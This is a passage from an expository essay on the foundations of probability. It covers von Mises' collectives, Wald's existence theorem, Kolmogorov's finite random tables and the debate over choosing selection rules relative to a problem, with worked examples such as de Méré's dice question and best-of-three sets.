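Wald proved the statement about families, but the statement about all rules is false for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, because each sequence has a rule that spoils it. Similarly, for every finite list of whole numbers there is a whole number larger than everything on the list, but no whole number is larger than all whole numbers.

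In logical notation, with $F$ for a countable family, $x$ for a sequence of frequency $p$ and $s$ for a rule, the true statement is

$$\forall F\;\exists x\;\forall s\in F:\ x \text{ passes } s,$$

and the false one is $\exists x\,\forall s:\ x$ passes $s$. In the true statement, $x$ comes after $F$ and may depend on it.

Almost every sequence passes any single rule, but it does not follow that almost every sequence passes them all. The halving trick in the proof by measure fails here because there are too many rules to list. Each sequence with frequency $p$ fails its own spoiling rule. The set of sequences that fail any one spoiling rule has measure zero, but together these sets include every sequence with frequency $p$. In the same way, a single point on a line has length zero, although the line consists of nothing but points.

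Suppose we fix a countable family of rules, toss a coin forever, and then let a critic who has seen all the results search the family for a rule that changes the frequency. With probability 1, the search fails. Seeing the results doesn't help the critic as long as the rule must come from the family.

A countable family of rules always has random sequences, but some uncountable families do too. One contains a rule for each way of leaving out some of the places 1, 10, 100, 1000, … and taking all the others, so it has as many rules as there are real numbers. Each rule skips at most seven of the first million places, so none can change a limiting frequency, and every sequence with a limiting frequency passes the whole family. Van Lambalgen describes a more interesting example from the mathematician Teturo Kamae, who found an uncountable set of selections that preserve frequencies in every sequence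 that passes the string-waiting rules of Popper, Copeland and Reichenbach.

### Kolmogorov's finite tables

Kolmogorov thought that limiting frequencies did nothing to justify applying probability to real problems, where the number of trials is always finite. For a long time he also believed that no rigorous mathematical theory of frequencies in long finite sequences was possible. Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, report that he had changed his mind about the second point by 1963. His work on the complexity of algorithms had convinced him that there are only a few simple selection rules, and a finite sequence can have nearly the same frequencies in all the subsequences that so few rules select.

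Kolmogorov's *On tables of random numbers* (1963) sets out the finite theory. In *On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers* (2003), Muchnik and Semenov explain his selection rules using a table of zeros and ones written on a row of face-down cards, one digit per card. A rule determines which card to turn over next and, before anyone turns it, whether to include its digit in the selection. That decision may depend on any of the digits already uncovered. Von Mises' gambler had to go through the sequence from left to right, but Kolmogorov allowed any order, so the 500th digit may help to decide whether to include the third.

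We first choose a minimum length $n$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a frequency $p$. A table is random to within $\varepsilon$, relative to a family of rules, if every rule that selects at least $n$ digits from it gets a proportion of ones within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. With $n=9$, $\varepsilon=0.06$ and $p=1/2$, Vitányi's 26 flips are random relative to the four rules we applied to them. Three of the rules selected at least nine flips, with frequencies of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.50. The fourth, which selects the flips that follow two ones in a row, got 0.20, but it does not count because it selected only five flips.

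Kolmogorov proved that such a table exists, for every $p$ and every table length from $n$ upwards, as long as the number of rules is at most

$$\tfrac12\,e^{2n\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the form in which Vitányi gives the bound. The length of the table does not appear in it. The bound depends only on how short a selection may be and how closely its frequency must agree with $p$:

| Shortest selection that counts, $n$ | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Number of rules allowed |
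|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0.05 | 57 |
| 2000 | 0.05 | 6,679 |
| 1000 | 0.1 | about 33 million |

The proof is a finite version of the measure argument. If the table is filled in by tossing a coin, the selected digits behave like independent tosses, whatever order the cards are turned in. For independent tosses, the probability that the proportion of ones is off by $\varepsilon$ or more at any point from the $n$th toss onwards is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $n=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 0.0135 for each rule. The probability that a table fails for at least one of 57 rules is therefore at most about 0.77, so at least one table passes them all. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the corresponding bound for all 33 million rules is about 0.14.

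Kolmogorov had only outlined his proof, so Muchnik and Semenov published a complete one. They state the theorem without the factor of one half but require $n$ to be at least $\varepsilon^{-4}$, which is 160,000 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Their version therefore does not cover selections of a thousand at either value. The figures in the table follow from the inequality in the previous paragraph, which has no such condition.

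The bound guarantees a table for any family below a certain size, but tables can also exist for larger families. For the 26 flips, with $n=9$ and $\varepsilon=0.06$, the bound is about 0.53, too low to guarantee a table for even one rule, yet the record passes four. If a family is large enough, though, every table fails at least one of its rules. Kolmogorov constructed such families using only rules whose places are all fixed at the outset. They were far larger than the families for which he could guarantee a table, and he asked for somebody to close the gap.

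Forty years later, Semenov and Muchnik's *An Improvement of Kolmogorov's Estimates Related to Random Number Generators* (2003) narrowed the gap between Kolmogorov's guarantee and his counterexample. For a table of ten billion digits, selections of at least $n = 10^8$ digits and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their version of the guarantee covers any family of fewer than about $2^{28,565}$ rules. Kolmogorov's counterexample needs a family of up to $2^{4,200,000}$ rules, while theirs needs fewer than $2^{29,437}$. The ratio of the exponents in their guarantee and counterexample approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, provided that $n$ is at least $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

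These exponents also measure how long the descriptions of the rules may be. Fewer than $2^m$ rules have a description shorter than $m$ bits, because there are fewer than $2^m$ such strings. In the ten-billion-digit example, therefore, a single table is random with respect to every rule that fits into about 3,500 characters of program text. With selections of a thousand and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the guarantee covers only rules with descriptions of at most four bits. A finite table can be random only relative to a limited set of rules, and Kolmogorov's bound shows how the size of that set grows with the amount of data.

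Kolmogorov did not develop this into a finite version of von Mises' theory. By 1965 he was defining randomness directly through the length of descriptions, without selection rules. Looking back from that later approach, *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) describes the 1963 construction as awkward. Having to state $n$, $\varepsilon$, $p$ and a family of rules before calling a table random is certainly cumbersome, but it makes explicit the choices that affect whether the table counts as random.

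### What von Mises took from Wald

Wald presented his results at the Geneva conference. Von Mises endorsed them in the proceedings and thought they vindicated his confidence that his axioms were consistent. He had already claimed that no calculation can lead to a contradiction, but with Wald's theorem he could now argue for it.

Von Mises gave the argument in his 1940 address. Suppose a calculation derives a new sequence $X'$ from a collective $X$. The derivation uses finitely many operations and therefore finitely many selection rules. To treat $X'$ as a collective as well, we need it to be invariant under some countable set of further rules, each of which corresponds to a rule on $X$. We also include every rule we get by applying these rules in succession. The full set is still countable, because we can list the finite chains of rules drawn from a list. By Wald's theorem, there is a definite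 sequence that is invariant under all of these rules. We can replace $X$ with that sequence and carry out the whole calculation on it, so a contradiction in the calculation would be a contradiction in ordinary mathematics.

The stand-in may well be a sequence that Wald's recipe produces, and a gambler who knew the recipe could win every bet on it. Von Mises had rejected the proposals of Copeland, Reichenbach and Popper because they allow predictable sequences. He could accept Wald's sequences here because he needed them only to show that the calculation is consistent, so they do not have to resemble the results of a real coin.

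Von Mises and Wald both regarded probability as an applied subject, and in any one application only finitely many rules matter. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that Wald did not expect anyone to use infinitely many. He argued that a logical system contains only countably many rules, so nobody could conceivably need a collective to satisfy more. This is convincing for calculations, since a calculation is a finite piece of writing, but less convincing for physical coins. A coin is the same whichever calculation we do, and van Lambalgen objects that we could have chosen a different one. A real sequence of tosses should therefore be invariant under the rules for all the calculations we might have done. Wald's theorem covers that demand too if we can list all the possible calculations in advance, but not if "all possible rules" is unrestricted.

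Fréchet admired Wald's ingenuity but was not persuaded, and complained that the theory had lost its original simplicity and elegance. Historians disagree about what he was objecting to. Van Lambalgen thinks it was the restriction to countable families, and finds the complaint hard to understand, since Wald's theorem only shows that the usual deductions are safe and changes none of them. Bienvenu and colleagues instead connect the complaint with a more elaborate kind of collective that Wald proposed in reply to Ville's criticism. If they are right, the complaint is easier to understand, because that proposal does make the definition more complicated.

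Even if Fréchet meant his objection to apply to countable families, he had a point about the definition, though not about the deductions. The definition now needs a family of rules, and the theorem doesn't help us choose one because it holds for every countable family.

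## How does the problem at hand decide which rules to fix?

Von Mises thought that nobody has to settle on one family of rules for every problem. He argued that each calculation uses only a few selections, and that it is enough to assume the sequence is invariant under those. Van Lambalgen, in *Roots of Randomness*, calls this position contextual.

In a later German edition of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, before Wald's results became known, von Mises described the axiom of randomness as an agreement. When someone working on a concrete task applies a certain selection to a collective, we agree to assume that the selection does not change the limiting frequencies, and the axiom contains nothing more. Since no task involves "all" selections, he argued, a restricted randomness suited to the task would always be enough, and the contradictions that anxious people fear cannot arise. In his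 1940 address, given in English, he likewise makes the assumption for selections that occur "within a certain investigation".

In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises criticized authors who "rejected" general randomness and put a restricted kind in its place. He argued that they must either leave unanswered every question that does not fit their arbitrary restriction, or count whatever randomness a task needs among the data of that task, which only changes the presentation. He had himself said that the second course was always open, and he regarded it as his own axiom in other words, so his objection was to fixing one narrow family of rules for all tasks and letting it determine which questions have answers. Popper, Copeland and Reichenbach, for example, admitted only rules that wait for a given string of results and then select the next toss. A sequence can pass all of those and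 still agree, toss for toss, with the record of some other coin, so their family is not enough to determine how often two coins both show a one.

### Four operations

To find the selections a task uses, we need to know what a calculation involves. According to the 1940 address, every problem in probability theory has the same form. We know the limiting frequencies in some collectives, derive a new sequence from them, and have to find its limiting frequencies. Von Mises recognised exactly four basic ways of deriving a new sequence.

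- *Selection* takes terms out by an admissible rule. The frequencies stay the same.
- *Mixing* merges outcomes. In his example, somebody rewrites the record of a die by replacing every 1 with a 2, every 3 with a 4 and every 5 with a 6. The new frequency of 2 is the sum of the old frequencies of 1 and 2.
- *Partitioning* keeps only the terms with certain outcomes, such as the even throws of a die. The frequency of a six among them is its old frequency divided by that of all even throws, so with a fair die it is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.
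- *Combination* joins the corresponding terms of two or more collectives into pairs, triples or longer groups.

Partitioning and selection both discard terms, but partitioning uses the outcome of a throw to decide whether to keep it, which an admissible selection rule may not do. Partitioning can therefore change the frequency of sixes from 1/6 to 1/3.

After each operation we have to check that the new sequence is still a collective, which we do by applying selection rules for the new sequence to the original one. If some selection changed the frequency of 2 in the rewritten record of the die, the same selection would have to change the frequency of 1 or of 2 in the original record. So if we assume that the selection leaves the frequencies in the original unchanged, it leaves those in the rewritten record unchanged too.

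We can illustrate the operations with a question the Chevalier de Méré made famous in the seventeenth century: what is the chance of at least one six in four throws of a die? We first mix, writing 1 for a six and 0 for anything else. Next we select the first throw of every group of four (places 1, 5, 9, …), then the second throws, the third and the fourth. We combine these four sequences into groups of four, and finally mix again, merging the fifteen groups that contain a 1. The group 0 0 0 0 has frequency $(5/6)^4\approx 0.482$, so the answer is about 0.518. Von Mises takes about five pages to solve this. *Probability, Statistics and Truth by Richard von Mises*, a review of the 1957 edition, says that readers used to the customary treatment would find the solution long and cumbersome, but grants that it brings out the meaning of the probabilities involved.

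We multiplied 5/6 by itself four times without giving a reason. The selections justify this step, and two tosses of one coin are enough to show how.

### Two tosses of one coin

Let $x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots$ be a collective in which ones have limiting frequency $p$, and cut it into pairs: $(x_1,x_2)$, $(x_3,x_4)$, and so on. How often are both members of a pair ones? Among the first $m$ pairs, let $A_m$ be the number that begin with a one and $B_m$ the number that consist of two ones. Then

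$$\frac{B_m}{m}=\frac{A_m}{m}\cdot\frac{B_m}{A_m}.$$

The first factor is the frequency of ones in the odd places, and the second is the frequency of ones in the even places that directly follow a one. Both selection rules are admissible, because each decides whether to select the $n$th term from $n$ and at most $x_{n-1}$. If the sequence is invariant under them, both factors tend to $p$ and the product tends to $p^2$.

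The other pairs follow by subtraction. If the even places also have frequency $p$, then pairs of the form 0 1 have frequency $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The odd places give the same value for 1 0, which leaves $(1-p)^2$ for 0 0. Altogether, van Lambalgen counts three selections:

1. the odd places;
2. the even places;
3. the even places that follow a one.

We need only these three rules for this task. To also show that the sequence of pairs is itself a collective, we would need more rules, because every selection among the pairs corresponds to selections among the single tosses.

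Vitányi's 26 flips make thirteen pairs. Six pairs begin with a one, and three of those six are double ones, so the frequency of double ones is 6/13 × 3/6 = 3/13, or about 0.23. For a fair coin, the limiting frequency is 0.25.

The third rule is indispensable. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and writes every result down twice:

1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 …

Ones have frequency 1/2 in the odd places and also in the even places. But every even place that follows a one contains a one, so half of all the pairs are double ones, not $p^2=1/4$ of them. A list of places drawn up beforehand, such as the primes, would not reveal this dependence. The terms in those places are results of separate tosses, each counted once or twice, so by the law of large numbers the frequency of ones among them tends to 1/2 with probability 1. A rule has to use the previous outcome to detect the dependence.

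### Two coins

Suppose we toss two coins side by side and get records $x$ and $y$. The frequency of double ones is the frequency of ones in $y$ times the frequency of ones in $x$ at the places where $y$ shows a one. The first factor tends to the limiting frequency of ones in $y$. The second tends to the limiting frequency of ones in $x$ if the second-coin rule leaves that frequency unchanged, which we can assume only if the coins are unrelated. If a magnet makes two fair coins always fall alike, each record may still be a collective, but double ones have limiting frequency 1/2 instead of 1/4.

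So for two coins we have to assume independence, and von Mises' theory specifies exactly what we assume. Suppose we select tosses of $y$ by any admissible rule, keep those on which $y$ shows a given outcome, and apply another admissible rule to the tosses of $x$ at the same places. The limiting frequency must still be that of $x$. Van Lambalgen contrasts this with Kolmogorov, who postulates that the probabilities multiply both for successive tosses of one coin and for tosses of two coins. In von Mises' theory, the product rule for one coin is a theorem about collectives, while the rule for two coins rests on a further assumption.

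Three records can be independent in pairs and still violate the product rule when taken together. Suppose that two fair coins are recorded as 0s and 1s, and a device shows a 1 whenever they disagree and a 0 whenever they agree. Each pair of the three records is independent, with double ones occurring at a frequency of 1/4. But three ones never occur together, although the product rule gives a frequency of 1/8. Von Mises' theory therefore also requires each record to be independent of the combination of the other two.

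### Best of three

Von Mises told the statisticians in 1940 that a simple problem about sets of games shows what a foundation of probability has to achieve. Two people play one game after another, and whoever wins two games out of three takes the set. Let $p$ be the first player's probability of winning a game and $q=1-p$ the probability of losing it. If they always play all three games, the first player takes the set with probability

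$$p^3+3p^2q.$$

For $p=0.6$ this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

In practice nobody plays the third game once the first two have settled the matter. The players start the next set instead. The first player can then win by taking two games straight off, or by taking the third after winning one and losing one in either order:

$$p^2+2p^2q.$$

For $p=0.6$ this is 0.36 + 0.288 = 0.648 again. The two expressions agree for every $p$, because $p^3+3p^2q=p^2(p+q)+2p^2q$ and $p+q=1$.

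It is tempting to say that they obviously agree, since a third game could not have changed the result of a set already won. That is true of any single set. But the game that would have been third now opens the next set, so from then on the sets consist of different games. We can see this in Vitányi's record, if we read a 1 as a win for the first player. With three games in every set, the results are

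0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0,

with two flips left over. If the players stop at two wins, the results are

0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0.

The same flips give eight sets in one case and ten in the other, and the eighth set has a different winner in each. Von Mises asked what principle allows us to say that two such sequences have the same limiting frequency.

His answer was that we only have to apply somewhat different selections. Five are enough for the sets that stop at two wins:

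- the first game of every set;
- the second game, if the first player won the first;
- the second game, if the first player lost the first;
- the third game, after a win and then a loss;
- the third game, after a loss and then a win.

All five rules are admissible. Where a set begins depends on how long the earlier sets took, but the results so far determine this before the next game starts. If the sequence is invariant under the five rules, the first player wins a share $p$ of the opening games, a share $p$ of the second games after a win, and so on, which gives that player a share $p^2+2p^2q$ of the sets. If every set has three games, we need the corresponding five rules at fixed positions, and they give the same total.

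The equality fails for a sequence that is not invariant. Take 1 1 0 0 0, repeated forever, which has limiting frequency 2/5. Played out in full, the sets are

110 001 100 011 000, with results 1 0 0 1 0,

and then the same again, so the first player takes 2/5 of them. If the players stop at two wins, the sets are

11 00 011 00 011 00 …, with results 1 0 1 0 1 0 …,

and the first player takes 1/2 of them. Neither figure is the 0.352 that the formula gives for $p=0.4$. In the second way of counting, every set after the first begins with a 0, so the rule "take the first game of every set" lowers the frequency of ones from 2/5 to 0.

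Von Mises went too far in claiming that no other approach to probability could deal with this problem, though his challenge to Fréchet was fair. Fréchet regarded probabilities as physical magnitudes that frequencies measure, so he would have to say that both sequences measure the same magnitude, and von Mises asked why they should. Kolmogorov's theory assumes that the games are independent, and Doob's theorem of 1936 then shows that the games picked out by each of the five rules behave like ordinary games. The example does show that the equality needs an assumption about the order of the results as well as their frequency, whether we call it independence or randomness.

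### When the rules are no longer few

Three rules were enough for two tosses and five for a best-of-three set, but other questions need many more. *Probability, Statistics and Truth* bases the laws of large numbers on the condition of randomness, since von Mises read them as statements about the arrangement of results within one long sequence. If the tosses of a fair coin are divided into blocks of a hundred, the law implies that most blocks contain roughly fifty ones. A limiting frequency of 1/2 does not guarantee this. If a thousand ones alternate with a thousand zeros forever, the limiting frequency is 1/2, but every block is all ones or all zeros.

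The number of rules we fix depends on what we want to know about the sequence. For blocks of 100 tosses, we can take the $i$th toss of every block, for each $i$, and the $j$th toss of every block whose $i$th toss was a one, for each pair with $i$ before $j$. That makes 100 + 4950 = 5050 rules. If the frequency of ones is 1/2 under all of them, we can calculate how often any two tosses in a block are both ones, and hence the average squared distance between a block's proportion of ones and 1/2. In the long run, at most a quarter of the blocks have a proportion that is off by 0.1 or more. For blocks of 10,000 tosses, about fifty million rules lower this limit to 1 in 400. To get the exact frequency of every possible block of 100, the same method uses a rule for each place in the block and each string of results before it, which makes $2^{100}-1$ rules, or about $10^{30}$.

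All these families are finite, so Wald's theorem easily covers them. But von Mises' remark that a task involves only a few selections holds for his examples, not for probability theory in general. Nobody could check $10^{30}$ rules one by one against a real coin.

### Is this a choice in advance?

In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (2022), Derr and Williamson credit von Mises with stressing the "ex ante choice" of randomness relative to the problem at hand. They cite page 89 of the 1981 printing of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, where a discussion headed "Restricted Randomness" begins, and page 12 of the *Mathematical Theory of Probability and Statistics* (1964), which Hilda Geiringer completed after von Mises' death. They also cite page 12 for their definition of a collective relative to a set of rules.

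"Relative to the problem at hand" describes von Mises' position exactly, and "ex ante" fairly describes what it implies. The rules come from how someone sets up a calculation, which doesn't require the outcomes. We found the five rules for a best-of-three set from the scoring system alone. Von Mises did not, however, state this as a requirement about time. Someone can calculate the probability of a set today and compare it with last year's games, as long as the record of those games did not influence the choice of rules.

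The word "choice" fits less well, because in von Mises' view we choose a question and that question determines the selection rules. Anyone who chooses the family of rules before having a question is open to his complaint about arbitrary restrictions.

The selection rules themselves also differ. Derr and Williamson define a selection rule as a list of places fixed before anyone sees the sequence, and note that von Mises let a rule depend on earlier outcomes. Their definition excludes the third selection for two tosses, and a coin whose every result appears twice could count as random. It is enough for asking whether one attribute is independent of another, but not for deriving the product rule for successive tosses.

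### One sequence, many calculations

Anyone who takes the contextual position still has to answer the objection that a real sequence must be invariant under all selections, because we could have done a different calculation with it. Van Lambalgen compares this objection to the argument in quantum mechanics that, because physicists could have measured a different quantity, the particle should have had a value for that quantity too.

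An example shows that the protest has substance. Take the two fair coins and the device that shows a 1 when they disagree, and write all three results down in turn: first coin, second coin, device, first coin, second coin, device, and so on. For instance:

0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 …

This sequence is invariant under the three selections for two tosses, so anybody who cuts it into pairs will find double ones with frequency 1/4, as the theory predicts. But anybody who cuts it into sets of three will find that ones are the majority in three quarters of the sets instead of half, because the possible sets are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The sequence is therefore random relative to the family of selections for pairs but not relative to the family for sets of three, and somebody who had only looked at pairs would not notice the problem.

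It does not follow that a real coin must be invariant under every selection. The argument assumes that the other calculations would have come out right if we had done them. People have good evidence for this with ordinary coins, since they have done many different calculations and found them reliable. But this evidence supports invariance only under the rules for calculations that anybody might reasonably do. Those rules exclude Kamke's list of the places where the ones stand, because nobody can set up a calculation with that list before knowing the outcomes. So "all" in the protest covers far fewer rules than "all" in Kamke's argument.

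One advantage of the contextual position, which van Lambalgen also recognises, is that we assume only as much invariance as a calculation needs, and if the result disagrees with experience, we know that the assumption was wrong. The sequence made from the coins and the device fails in this way when somebody counts sets of three. But the position does not explain why one coin should satisfy the assumptions of so many unrelated calculations. Van Lambalgen thinks that explaining why probability theory applies to the world takes more than von Mises' agreement, and that in 1919 von Mises had at least tried to provide an explanation through admissibility. Von Mises would presumably have answered that the success of all these calculations is a fact of experience, like the stability of frequencies.

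### Could we drop the condition altogether?

Vervoort, who defends von Mises on most points, thinks frequency theorists can do without the randomness condition because one can prove Kolmogorov's axioms from frequencies without it. He cites a proof that the philosopher Gillies published in 2000. But van Lambalgen argues that anyone who interprets probabilities as frequencies and accepts the usual rules is committed to collectives.

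Most of the proof takes only a few lines. A relative frequency is never negative, and the frequency of getting some outcome is 1. If two outcomes exclude each other, the number of times either occurs is the sum of their separate counts, so their frequencies add. These facts hold after any number of trials, and therefore also in the limit. Kolmogorov's remaining axiom extends the addition to infinitely many events, and limiting frequencies do not always satisfy it. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … each number has limiting frequency 0, but the frequency of getting some number is 1. Von Mises added this axiom separately when he needed it.

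The proof does not assume randomness, so it applies to 0 1 0 1 … as well as to coin tosses. With probability 1/2 for each outcome, that sequence satisfies the rules just listed, even though it never has two ones in a row. This is consistent with Kolmogorov's axioms, which do not include the product rule. Kolmogorov used that rule to define independence, and people who apply his theory to a coin add the assumption that the tosses are independent.

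Van Lambalgen starts from that added assumption and runs the derivation for two tosses backwards. Suppose that the four kinds of pair have the limiting frequencies that the product rule gives them. Then the ones in the odd places have frequency

$$p(1-p)+p^2=p,$$

and by the same sum so do the ones in the even places. Among the even places that follow a one, the frequency of ones is the frequency of double ones divided by that of pairs beginning with a one, which is

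$$\frac{p^2}{p}=p.$$

The sequence is therefore invariant under all three selections. Anyone who uses $p^2$ as the frequency of double ones assumes this invariance, even if they don't mention it. Similarly, if the product rule holds for pairs of tosses of two coins, the frequency of ones for one coin stays the same when we select only the tosses where the other shows a one.

The two claims are compatible, because one is about the axioms alone and the other is about the axioms together with the product rule. They differ only over what a frequency theory of probability needs to contain. One of Vervoort's thought experiments suggests that it needs more than the axioms. An engineer, Bob, builds a machine in which a hidden pin knocks a soft die upward, striking it at 20,000 positions in a fixed order, so that each face comes up one time in six. Alice, who cannot see the pin, records the results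 and finds that every face has frequency 1/6. In Vervoort's view, she has measured six genuine probabilities. But she cannot work out from them how often two sixes come up in succession, because that depends on the order Bob gave the positions, and he could have arranged them so that a six never follows a six. If Alice predicts 1/36, she is assuming invariance under the selections for two throws.

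Von Mises had terms for both cases. Derr and Williamson note that he called a limiting frequency in an arbitrary sequence a "chance" and reserved "probability" for collectives. Vervoort's proof shows that chances already obey the rules of addition, but multiplying them for successive trials requires randomness. The amount of randomness required depends on the calculation. The product rule for pairs forces invariance under only three selection rules. The sequence made from two coins and a device shows this, because it obeys the product rule for pairs but not for sets of three.

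## Can a given sequence be made random by choosing the rules afterwards?

The contextual approach derives the selection rules from a question. Someone could instead start with a sequence they want to call random and look for rules that allow it. Derr and Williamson object that this is too easy, because for a given sequence we can always construct a set of rules relative to which it is random. They therefore want us to formalise randomness for the problem first and judge sequences only afterwards.

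Their claim is true of every sequence that has a limiting frequency, and the proof is short.

### Fitting a family to a sequence

Let $x$ be a sequence with limiting frequency $p$, and let $F_x$ be the family of all selection rules that pick infinitely many terms from $x$ with the same limiting frequency $p$. Then $x$ is random relative to $F_x$, because its limiting frequency exists and every rule in $F_x$ preserves it. It is also random relative to any subfamily of $F_x$, including the empty one. Kamke did the reverse and kept only a rule that changes the limiting frequency.

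For 0 1 0 1 …, the rule "take every $k$th place" is in $F_x$ exactly when $k$ is odd. If $k$ is odd, the places $k, 2k, 3k, \ldots$ are alternately odd and even, so the selected terms are again 0 1 0 1 … and the frequency stays at 1/2. If $k$ is even, all the places are even and the rule selects only ones. The sequence is therefore random relative to the infinite family of rules with $k = 1, 3, 5, \ldots$, and it fails every rule with even $k$.

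Other rules divide in the same way:

| Rule | Places | Terms selected from 0 1 0 1 … | Limiting frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth place | 5, 10, 15, 20, … | 0 1 0 1 … | 1/2 |
| Square numbers | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 0 1 0 1 … | 1/2 |
| Triangular numbers | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, … | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 … | 1/2 |
| Every fourth place | 4, 8, 12, 16, … | 1 1 1 1 … | 1 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, … | 0 1 0 0 1 0 … | 1/3 |

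Somebody could show us the top three rows, add all the odd values of $k$, and truthfully report that the sequence has passed infinitely many tests.

We might try to block this by requiring that whenever a family contains two rules, it also contains the rule that applies one after the other, since von Mises' calculations apply rules in succession. The full family $F_x$ for 0 1 0 1 … does not meet this requirement. The rule "take places 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on" is harmless on the original sequence, where it selects 0 1 0 1 …. But if we first select the triangular numbers, which gives 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 …, and then apply this rule, we get only zeros. The smaller family of rules that take every $k$th place for odd $k$ does meet the requirement, because taking every third place and then every fifth of those is the same as taking every fifteenth place, and the product of two odd numbers is always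 odd. So the requirement still allows a family fitted to the sequence.

A large family is no protection either. Derr and Williamson's rules are fixed lists of places, and we can draw up such a list at random by tossing a fair coin for every place and taking the places where it lands heads. In the long run this list contains about half of the ones in $x$ and about half of the zeros, so by the strong law of large numbers the selected terms have limiting frequency $p$ with probability 1. This works for any $x$ with a limiting frequency. Vitányi's 26 flips happen to illustrate it neatly. If we go to the twelve places where the record shows a one and take the terms of 0 1 0 1 … there, we get

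0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1,

which is six ones out of twelve. We could make a million lists in this way, or a countable infinity of them, and 0 1 0 1 … would pass them all with probability 1. The most predictable of sequences is random relative to almost every list of places.

Choosing the rules afterwards cannot make every sequence random. A sequence with no limiting frequency, such as the one made of ever longer blocks of ones and zeros, is not random relative to any family of rules, even the empty one, because the first condition for a collective requires a limiting frequency whatever the rules are. We also cannot choose $p$ freely, because a sequence has at most one limiting frequency.

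For a finite table, the verdict can depend on Kolmogorov's minimum length $n$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$ as much as on the rules, so anyone who has seen the flips can choose these values to get the answer they want. Vitányi's flips passed our four rules with $n = 9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.06$. They fail with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because the prime places have frequency 0.44. They also fail with $n = 5$, because the five flips that follow two ones now count, and their frequency is 0.20.

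### Copying a coin out of 0 1 0 1 …

Given a completely predictable sequence, a single rule can extract a subsequence that looks as random as we like. This is easy to confuse with Derr and Williamson's claim, which is also true.

Let $y_1, y_2, y_3, \ldots$ be any record of coin tosses, written in zeros and ones. Divide 0 1 0 1 … into pairs. From the $k$th pair take the 0 if $y_k = 0$ and the 1 if $y_k = 1$, which means taking place

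$$n_k = 2k - 1 + y_k.$$

Vitányi's record begins 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1, so we take places 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 11, 14, 16, 17 and 20 of the given sequence, where the terms are the same. We can copy the whole record, or any other, in this way.

The trick works with any sequence that contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. We read on until we find the digit we need, take it, and repeat. In general such a rule is not admissible, because it looks at a term before deciding whether to take it. With 0 1 0 1 …, we know the pattern and can choose the places $n_k$ without looking at the terms, and these places form a list that satisfies von Mises' formula of 1940.

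Copying $y$ in this way does not make 0 1 0 1 … random. The selected terms are random because $y$ is, and the alternating sequence only supplies the digits. Whether the rule changes the frequency of ones also depends on $y$. If half of the tosses in $y$ are ones, the frequency stays at 1/2 and the rule belongs to the fitted family $F_x$. If $y$ comes from a biased coin that shows a one a third of the time, the rule changes the frequency to 1/3, and 0 1 0 1 … fails it. Derr and Williamson's objection is about the whole sequence and a family of rules that it passes, so the copying trick neither supports nor weakens that objection.

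### What the timing can change

It isn't obvious why it should matter when we choose the rules. "Random relative to a family" describes a relation between a sequence and a set of rules, as "divisible by" describes a relation between two numbers. Fifteen is divisible by three whichever number we thought of first. Derr and Williamson's formal definition takes a set of rules and a sequence and does not mention time; the requirement that the rules be chosen *ex ante* appears in the surrounding prose. So the alternating sequence is random relative to the rules with odd $k$, and someone who discovers this after seeing the sequence has made no mistake.

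Derr and Williamson, referring to Vladimir Vovk's 1993 paper *A logic of probability*, reply that choosing the rules afterwards undermines the concept of randomness, which should capture a typicality, incompressibility, unpredictability or independence that the sequence already had. I don't think the "already had" requirement supports their objection, because a family fitted afterwards still reflects facts that were already true of the sequence. Every third place of 0 1 0 1 … had frequency 1/2 before anybody asked about it, as did the places selected by every other rule in $F_x$.

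How we chose the rules does affect how much we learn from hearing that a sequence has passed them. Suppose a sequence is either an ordinary record of fair coin tosses or one in which every result was written down twice, and we want to know which. Hearing that it passed a test favours the ordinary record to the extent that a pass is more probable for an ordinary record than for a doubled one.

If the family contains the rule "take the even places that follow a one", an ordinary coin passes with probability 1 and the doubled record, as we have seen, with probability 0, so learning that a sequence passed settles which of the two produced it. Now suppose the family consists of the rules that take places $k, 2k, 3k, \ldots$ for odd $k$. An ordinary coin passes with probability 1, and so does the doubled record. When $k$ is 3 or more, the chosen places never include both copies of one toss, and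 when $k=1$ we take everything and still get 1/2. Learning that a sequence passed this family therefore doesn't help us decide which of the two produced it.

Finally, suppose that somebody looks at the sequence, drops every rule it fails and reports that it has passed the rest. The sequence will pass with probability 1 whatever its source. Even a sequence of alternating digits would pass, as would any other sequence with a limiting frequency. Similarly, a teacher who ignored every question a pupil got wrong would give everybody full marks. Each answer counted would be right, but we would learn nothing from the marks.

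So passing is evidence of randomness only if the sequence could have failed. The mathematical statement "$x$ is random relative to $F$" means the same thing however $F$ was chosen, but its value as evidence depends on whether $F$ would have been the same for a different $x$.

If we have all of $F_x$ and know that it is complete, we can learn a great deal about $x$ from the rules that are missing. For the alternating sequence, all the even values of $k$ are missing, which reveals that the sequence has a pattern. The fitted family misleads us only when we don't know which rules were left out.

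Derr and Williamson note in a footnote that the trick also works on other definitions of randomness, such as Ville's. Ville judged a sequence by whether gamblers with various betting strategies could get rich on it. Someone who has seen the sequence can keep only the strategies that lose, so replacing selection rules with something stronger doesn't remove the difficulty. The same freedom exists in the theory of fair machine learning, where the rules are the groups of people someone chooses to compare.

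### Does the choice have to come first?

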